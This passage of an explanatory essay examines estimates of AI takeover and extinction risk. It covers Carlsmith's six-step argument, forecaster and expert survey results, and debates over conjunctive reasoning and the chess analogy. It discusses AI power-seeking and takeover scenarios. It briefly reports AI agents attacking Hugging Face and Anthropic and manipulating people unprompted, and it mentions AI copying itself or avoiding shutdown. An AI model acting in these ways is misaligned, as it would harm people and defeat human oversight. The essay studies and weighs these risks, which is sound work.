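The last step in Carlsmith's argument is that permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe. In one hypothetical takeover, AI kills no one, and people live comfortably on Earth until the sun burns out, but they have no say in how the AI uses everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because humanity could have filled the stars with life and would instead be living in a "terrarium". Someone who cares mainly about people now alive and their grandchildren might think this life better than what most people in history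 have had. Someone else might not care about the stars but find it intolerable that people could never again govern themselves.

Experts could all accept the same forecast, such as a 20% chance of takeover and a 5% chance of extinction, and still report different risks of catastrophe, depending on whether they counted any takeover as a catastrophe or only extinction. Better evidence about AI would not remove this difference, because they would already agree on the forecast.

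The difference also affects what researchers should tell the public. In the discussion of Soares's essay, a critic objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If researchers don't actually expect near-certain death, the critic said, predicting it would frighten people into supporting a cause they might not share. Soares replied that he does expect something he would call death. He also thinks many people who say they care only about their own circle would change their minds on reflection. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

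A few prominent people doubt that human extinction would be so bad. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards). Sutton asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI killed everyone, given that humans had succeeded earlier species. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

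Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they care about non-human minds too, and hope that people will one day build minds greater than their own. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and would probably leave the galaxies without anyone who could enjoy them. That is a forecast, which evidence could in principle support or refute. Whether a flourishing machine civilisation could make up for the killing of eight billion people is a moral question. Someone who gives Carlsmith's last step a low probability may therefore expect AI to rule kindly, or may not much care who rules.

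## Whether missing detail makes catastrophe less likely

A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, though it is often easier to believe. The race ending of *AI 2027* includes a 6–4 committee vote, a merger of two AI systems in 2029 and an attack in mid-2030. Each detail is one more thing that has to happen, so the whole story is far less probable than the claim that AI takes over somehow. Refuting the story therefore rules out only a small share of the takeover risk, unless the objection applies to other stories too.

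The fact that nobody has fully described an AI takeover is not, by itself, a reason to think one unlikely. But if capable people look hard for a way that AI could defeat humanity and can't find one, that is some evidence that no such way exists. Anyone estimating the risk also has to decide how many separate things must go wrong, and that choice can change the estimate a great deal.

### Six steps, two sets of estimates

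Carlsmith gave each of his six steps a probability in 2021. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to do the same. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Each figure below assumes that the earlier steps have come true, and the deadline is 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
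| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Highly capable AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Practically all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
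| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were the more worried group about the first three steps. Their answers there multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. On the last three steps they come to 0.5%, about fifty times lower than Carlsmith's 25%. The biggest single difference is at the fifth step, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times as high. The two sides mostly agreed that people would build dangerous AI. They disagreed about whether it would go on to beat everyone. (The sixth step is partly a moral question. Without it, the chance that humanity loses power is about 5.4% on Carlsmith's numbers and 0.5% on the superforecasters'.)

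The superforecasters' own overall answer was 1%, five times what their answers to the separate steps imply. Some of that difference may come from using medians. For example, three forecasters might answer two questions with 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median answer to each question is 10%, and multiplying these medians gives 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

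On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, if such AI arrived by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that it would, which implies about a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by this route alone, over a much longer period.

All these figures are now out of date. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% within about a year of the original report. He had never held the 5% firmly. In the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that low and high inputs gave totals from 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

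One way to update the old estimates is to treat the steps that now look settled as certain. If the first two were certain, Carlsmith's other four would multiply to about 10%, but the superforecasters' would still multiply to only 0.3%, because nearly all their doubt was about the later steps. This method works only if Carlsmith and the superforecasters, in 2021 and 2023, properly imagined a world in which the first two steps had already come true.

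### The case against long chains

A *conjunctive argument* needs all of its steps to hold. Pinker criticized the case for AI catastrophe for relying on such an argument in a 2023 exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. He said that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones, until the deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals".

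Steckler argues the same way from the number of military obstacles. If an AI faced ten unrelated obstacles and had an 80% chance of overcoming each, its chance of overcoming all ten would be only about 11%.

One participant in the discussion of the *Draft report* objected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was too low, because 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070 seemed far too high. Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. People should doubt Bob's next prediction even if it turns out to be right, so a low probability can be reasonable without proof that the event won't happen.

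Another participant thought that, before considering any evidence, we should think a specific event less likely to happen than not. Most things as specific as humans building an AI that outmanoeuvres them and permanently takes their power never happen. People take this one seriously because of an argument, so if they have no other evidence, they should ask how likely the argument is to be right. That seems correct, and it puts the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe. How hard that burden is to meet depends on how certain each step of the argument is. Even an argument with six steps can be strong if each is nearly certain, though it is weak if they are doubtful.

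Forecasters also have a practical reason to split a question into steps. According to a third participant, people who forecast world politics tend to overestimate the chance that a suggestive early event will lead to a dramatic outcome, such as a clash between two countries leading to war. Asking about each step in between usually lowers the estimate.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By the following spring Trump had got through four. At 50% each, he would have had a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%.

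In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to illustrate the general mistake of splitting an event into many steps, misjudging each one, and ending up with a probability that is too low. This happens mainly because people fail to imagine the world in which the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has been winning for months is stronger than the one Silver was picturing in August. People may also treat a step as necessary when the event could happen without it. And they tend to give each step a moderate probability, so anyone can get a low total by listing more steps.

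Nate Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He pointed out that if someone gives about 50% to each of *n* steps, the total will be about 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith had offered both a three-step and a six-step version of the argument, and his 5% falls between those two figures. Soares worried that the 5% came mostly from the format.

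Soares's quick answers to the six steps were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His answers to the three-step version came to 77%, so he got a lower number from the longer list even though he was on guard against the fallacy. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, shared some of Soares's concerns in his review of the report. His answers were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%.

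The same six questions have produced totals of 0.2%, 5%, 30% and 69%, so the format evidently doesn't force a low number. The fallacy also explains the superforecasters' total badly, because their most important answer was 5%, not a cautious middle value. If they had answered 50% at that step, their total would have been ten times higher, but still only 2%. The fallacy better explains Carlsmith's original figure, since four of his six answers were between 40% and 65%. In his replies to Soares, he said he was thinking of revising the fifth, because AI is more likely to be able to take over completely in a world where it does a trillion dollars of damage than in most others.

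Some people who use step-by-step estimates thought Yudkowsky had gone too far. He had called one such estimate, about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Its creator, Jeff Kaufman, answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He still thinks the method is useful because it makes people think through the steps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered the best forecasters using the method all the time.

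Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, so any error must be in the steps or the numbers. Carlsmith told Soares that some claims really are long chains, such as a prediction that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He said a good argument should be divided into the parts it really has, and he thought the AI case has at least three: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is difficult, and people fail to make it safe and die. Reasonable people can doubt each of these for different reasons.

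### When the steps share a cause

The chance that several steps all happen can depend heavily on whether the steps affect one another. Suppose someone thinks each of five steps is 50% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%.

But perhaps the world is one of two equally likely kinds. In the dangerous kind, AI is hard to control and each step has a 90% chance. In the safe kind, each has a 10% chance. Any step alone is still 50% likely, but the chance of all five is about 30%, because it is 59% in the dangerous world and close to zero in the safe one.

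| Step | Chance considered alone | Chance once all the earlier steps have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 3% | 30% |

The figures in the right-hand column rise because each step that happens is evidence that this is the dangerous world. After the first step, the dangerous world is already nine times as likely as the safe one. The correct figures here are 89% and 90%, though someone who wanted to sound modest would find it hard to give them for events that seemed to have a 50% chance at the start.

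How far this applies to AI depends on whether the steps toward an AI catastrophe share a common cause. Soares thinks that if events start to follow a list written in advance, whoever wrote it probably understood something about the situation, so the later items deserve more trust. Carlsmith suggests that very fast progress by a single developer, or civilisation's general incompetence at handling such problems, might cause several steps at once. But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and either how soon AI arrives or how well people respond to it. If he is right, a good estimate for the five-step example would be between 3% and 30%.

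One step can also make the next less likely. In the same exchange, Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before anyone gets it under control. He would expect a fierce reaction, with bans on research and perhaps even countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. That reaction to the fourth step would make the fifth less likely.

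Soares expects people to waste such a warning, as he predicted they would waste the one from COVID-19. He also thinks they probably won't get one, because few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He therefore considers the fifth step nearly certain given the fourth. The probability someone gives step five depends heavily on their beliefs about warning shots, and a reader who sees only 5% or 95% can't tell what those beliefs were.

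### Many routes to the same end

People who expect a catastrophe often prefer a *disjunctive argument*, whose conclusion follows if any one of several routes leads to catastrophe. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, since the chance that all ten fail is about 60%. Refuting any one route would leave most of the risk in place.

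This changes if all ten routes depend on the same condition. Suppose each requires an AI that wants power over people, and the chance of such an AI is 10%. The total then cannot exceed 10%, however many routes there are. For each route to keep its 5% chance, it would have to succeed half the time once such an AI existed. Two routes would then give a total of 7.5%, and the other eight together would add only about 2.5 percentage points.

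Most of the routes in takeover stories depend on the same conditions. An AI that seizes an army's weapons, one that builds its own and one that talks generals into standing down must all have a motive for doing so and be capable enough to succeed. Adding nanotechnology or a new kind of cyberattack to the list won't persuade anyone who doubts the motive. Gradual disempowerment adds more to the likelihood of catastrophe, because it could happen even if no AI wanted power.

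One participant in the discussion of the *Draft report* warned that lists of alternative paths to an outcome can mislead as easily as lists of necessary steps, since several "not-too-improbable" paths can seem to add up to near certainty. Soares calculates that giving 50% to each of six independent ways to survive produces a 98% chance of survival, just as giving 50% to each of six necessary steps produces a 2% chance of catastrophe. These are the same calculation, so recasting Carlsmith's argument as a list of ways to survive does not correct any bias in it.

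Soares suggests listing what survival requires instead. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares made up the numbers to show what such an argument looks like. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold, for instance if AI came sooner but alignment turned out to be easy. This is a good reply, and one of Yudkowsky's objections to conjunctive arguments for safety is the same: the list treats a condition as necessary when there may be a way around it.

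Lifland had a more specific worry about Carlsmith's six steps. They focus attention on whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, but safety requires that no developer releases such a system, at least until somebody can prevent it for good. Here too, the total risk depends on how far the developers' risks share a cause. If ten developers each ran an independent 2% risk every year, the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster would be only 13%. But the number of developers would hardly matter if they all used the same safety method and it either worked for everyone or failed for everyone.

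### Predicting the winner without the moves

The AI Futures Project's chess comparison is meant to show that a prediction doesn't need detail, since even a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their past results, someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and someone 800 points above should score about 99%. These predictions require only the players' ratings, not their moves. But the ratings come from many earlier games under the same rules, and nobody has such ratings for humanity and a superintelligence.

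Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists further differences. Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a computer to look many moves ahead. Generals must act without knowing where all the enemy's forces are or what they will do. Chess players also start with equal pieces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game, while a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Even in chess, skill cannot make up for every disadvantage, since a grandmaster with only a king can't give checkmate and so can't beat anybody.

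The review adds that the physicists and codebreakers who helped the Allies win the Second World War did not end up in charge. Politicians less brilliant than Enrico Fermi or Alan Turing kept control without difficulty. This is weaker evidence, because neither man was trying to take over or was far better than everyone else at everything.

Kaveh accepts that a machine could be better than the best human at almost everything, but he thinks comparing the physical world to a chessboard badly underestimates its friction and material bottlenecks. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that because the future is hard to predict, an AI's long, clever plans may go wrong too.

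Understanding AI finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training an AI resembles evolution because nobody, however clever, can predict the specific results. But they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". If even very clever predictors can't predict some systems, living things may be among them, and the AI would have to do slow experiments as people do. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would understand much that people don't. That may be true, but then the prediction depends on an ability that nobody has yet observed, and the chess comparison adds no evidence for it.

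A person can also get about even odds against a chess program by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. The review therefore argues that asking whether AI will be smarter than humans is less useful than asking whether the best AI would be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. But a chess program gives its best move to whoever asks, and an AI adviser with unintended aims might not. A second AI helps only if people can trust it or at least stop it from cooperating with the first.

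A closer precedent may be what humans have done to other animals. There were no fixed rules, many of the animals were much stronger, and none of them could have foreseen rifles or fishing fleets. Humans came to dominate them anyway, but this took a very long time, and people still haven't managed to get rid of rats. Human dominance is also a single case, which is a poor basis for a confident forecast.

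By 2026 AI had begun to defeat human defences outside games, as in the attack on Hugging Face. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a similar incident at Anthropic, in which agents also manipulated people. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack either target. But several groups of agents formed over the summer, and none lasted. Breaking into a system is also much easier than beating a government that knows it is under attack.

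The chess comparison is sound in a limited sense. If an AI were far ahead of people at everything that mattered and had enough resources to use that advantage, it would be reasonable to expect it to win by some method nobody had thought of. Kaveh and the book's other critics dispute whether an AI would ever be in that position, and the comparison can't settle that.

### How much a missing route should count

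Coxon found specific scenarios hard to convey. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator.'" A film has plenty of detail, but that detail is meant to entertain and is little evidence of what is likely.

Coxon's difficulty may arise because no workable scenario exists, because many exist but each is too improbable to be convincing alone, or because the likeliest ones use technology that doesn't exist yet. Only the first explanation would be good news, and how much weight to give it depends on how likely people would be to find a workable scenario if there were one.

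Suppose someone has a 30% credence that a very capable AI could find a way to defeat humanity, and analysts then search for such a way and find none. The credence should fall to about 2% if the analysts had a 95% chance of finding a way that existed, but only to about 20% if they had a 40% chance.

A failed search for catastrophic methods that need only known technology would be fairly strong evidence that none exist, because soldiers, biologists and engineers know what to look for. RAND did find a threat, heat-trapping industrial gases, and described what an AI would need in order to use them, which gives governments something to watch for. A failed search is much weaker evidence against methods that depend on undiscovered science, since nobody in 1800 could have described an attack with nuclear weapons.

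Much of the argument for an easy AI victory relies on methods of this second kind. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith said that stories of a decisive AI advantage get harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking. He also thought "things we can't think of right now" might be the biggest danger. Soares counted unknown tricks of physics among the means that would easily be enough for an AI to win.

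Unknown possibilities could help people too. Soares expects disaster, but most of his hope comes from some surprise he hasn't thought of. If an AI might discover an attack that nobody can imagine, people might discover an equally unforeseen defence or way to make AI safe. A superintelligence might find more of these surprises than people would, but that depends on how far ahead it is and whose side other AI systems are on. Uncertainty about the future doesn't settle either question.

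Kaveh has a good reason to ask for more detail about how AI would kill people, even if no particular story is likely to come true. *AI 2027* gives dates and production figures, so he and others can check them and say which parts would have to change. The claim that AI would find some way to kill people is more probable than any one scenario, but nobody can learn much from criticising it because it contains nothing to check.

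## What expert surveys and forecasting studies found

Researchers have asked thousands of experts and forecasters how dangerous AI is, and their estimates of the risk range from less than 0.1% to more than 20%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them. The rest is real disagreement, which eight weeks of organised debate barely reduced.

### Slow progress and rapid progress

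The newest forecasts come from LEAP, the panel whose median expert expects artificial general intelligence around 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

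The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive, or roughly 800 million, die within five years. They gave one answer for a world where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and another for a world where it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

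| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk about fivefold. That matches the forecasts for later dates, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

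Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about smaller AI disasters, despite their reputation for being less worried. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

The table's two columns give a forecast only when they are combined using the probability of rapid progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 10% chance of rapid progress would make the overall risk by 2100 about 3%, and a 60% chance would make it about 7%.

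The experts in LEAP's survey predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. Their average answer was 23%. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, described this as a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal explains the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The two claims differ in the same way that predicting a party will win 55% of the vote differs from giving it a 55% chance of winning the election.

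The three imaginary experts below hold quite different views about AI, but all of them should answer 23%.

| Own probability of rapid progress | Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 23% |

The institute corrected the wording. It defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, but anyone can count votes and use them to score the predictions. It also said that its main findings did not depend on this result, and titotal accepted that. But the correction could not show what the experts believed. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the 23% probably averages answers based on several different readings of it.

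Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress had no matching option, and presenting this scenario as the cautious case may have led others to predict faster progress.

### A lower bar for catastrophe

A second set of results, also from June 2026, looks far more alarming. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for a project at MIT. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own, with three rounds between September and November 2025. For each kind of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from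 negligible to catastrophic.

For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% if companies and governments carried on as before. The estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for misalignment. They fell to 12%, 12% and 9% if companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

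LEAP's median expert gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid AI progress, about a twentieth of the highest MIT figure. Most of this gap probably comes from the MIT study's definition of catastrophe, which included any event that killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage, or caused comparable harm to something less tangible, such as a global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the damage threshold. An expert could therefore expect AI-assisted cybercrime to cause a "catastrophe" but think a takeover almost impossible.

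The two studies also averaged differently, with LEAP reporting medians and Saeri and colleagues reporting means. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is about 11%. The difference matters because the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, where there is no history to go on. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it describes uncertainty about the mean, and individual answers could be much further apart.

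Recruitment may have raised the figures too. The researchers invited 826 people, and 163 took part. The rest of the panel volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Experts also rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also warn against combining the 24 figures into a chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and would tend to occur together.

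### Eight weeks of argument

People also disagree greatly when they answer the same question. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., *Risk Analysis*, 2025) examines an attempt to find out why. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

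The sceptics and the worried participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The arguments had little to do with even that small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

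The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. They looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

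That seems very little for one of the best questions they could find. The institute's example of an informative question helps explain it. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might think there is a 20% chance of some event that would lower their estimate to about 6%; otherwise, they would raise it to about 30%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might have a different question, with a 20% chance of an answer that would raise their estimate to 3.4%; otherwise, they would lower it to 0.4%. Both would learn a lot by their own standards. But even if the first person got the reassuring answer and the second got the alarming one, the first would still be more worried.

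The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who said real demonstrations would. The Hugging Face attack is much closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything that existed in 2023. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks they would mostly take such changes as a sign of important new evidence, though some may simply defer to people they respect.

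They did not disagree about whether very capable AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
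- whether killing every human would stay difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The most striking difference was over when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Such answers reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

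The gap also depended heavily on which outcome the institute asked about.

| Outcome | Worried group | Sceptics | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 to 1 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 to 1 |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 to 1 |

The first row uses a very demanding definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity had to go extinct, or, for at least a million years, either the population had to stay below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left ten million people living under a booming machine economy would not count. One reader of the study thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing on extinction could be misleading.

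The last row covers extinction, the death of half the population because of misalignment, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics thought AI would probably do its worst damage after 2100, and many found even their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

The experiment can't show how common either view is among experts, because it included only 22 people and the institute chose them because they disagreed. It is better evidence about why intelligent people who understand each other can still disagree so widely.

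### Causes and predictions more than values

The participants in that experiment mostly disagreed about how the world works, and a much larger collection of arguments shows the same pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. AI models broke each argument into its premises and labelled them as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. The models then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the premises that caused each conflict.

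| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often guests used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claims | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Value judgements | 11% | 17% |

A typical dispute is the one between the AI scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks many good systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and start modifying themselves, and says that people could not try again after an existential failure.

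The method can detect conflicts over values. When guests discussed AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were over value judgements, because people differed over whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person.

The evidence still comes from only one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and most of the paired speakers never debated each other. Speakers left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not test how well the models had classified the disagreements.

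Koçak and colleagues argue that research can narrow causal disputes and that disagreements over forecasts will resolve with time. The eight-week experiment suggests that this could take a long time, since resolving one of its best questions would close only a twentieth of the gap by 2030. Values could also matter more than the 11% figure implies, because people who all oppose human extinction may still disagree about whether comfortable survival under AI rule is acceptable.

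### The 2022 tournament and what has changed

The experiment grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or other dangers. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

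The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the death of more than 10% of humanity, their figures were 12% and about 2%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the specialists also gave higher odds of catastrophe from any cause, 20% against the superforecasters' 9%, so part of the gap was not specific to AI. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

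The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* weakens the argument for siding with the superforecasters because of their track record. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. The superforecasters also badly underestimated some AI progress. They gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025.

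It is harder to say whether experts have become more worried. LEAP used the same threshold of 10% of humanity in 2026, and its median expert gave a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Both figures are below the 12% that the tournament's AI specialists gave four years earlier. But LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, and its forecasts assume a particular speed of progress, so the comparison can't show that opinions changed.

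### Five per cent or three per cent

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The figure includes outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose power, though people often quote it as a 5% chance of extinction.

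Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought they took the perspective of people who already feared AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others declined for the same reason, the answers would overstate how worried researchers are.

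AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a related worry, that sceptics might have quit partway through. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and even if the missing 5% were the least worried, the median answer would still be 5%. This is a good answer about dropouts, but it doesn't cover those who, like Dietterich, never took part. Only about one in seven of the invited researchers did. Half of them gave 5% or more, so the only certain conclusion is that at least 7% of everyone invited holds that view. The true share is probably much higher, but nobody knows what the others would have said.

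Wording can have an even larger effect than recruitment. In one survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and mentioned unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, for comparison. Experts are more used to probabilities, but few have any practice estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

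In April 2026, *Nature* repeated the claim that few AI scientists rank extinction as their top worry. The claim probably comes from the other large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the team invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. It asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4% were about alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%.

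O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future, and for giving them no room to say what they were worried about. An open question avoids both problems, but it records only the worry that comes first. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, answers "Our survey suggests not". This goes further than the evidence, because someone can be concerned about a danger without ranking it first. The survey's response rate of about 8% also leaves even more room for unrepresentative answers than AI Impacts had.

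Both results could be true of the same researcher. Someone who sees a 5% chance of losing everything to AI, perhaps decades from now, might still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening. Similarly, a driver might worry about traffic every day and rarely think about a fatal crash, but still wear a seat belt.

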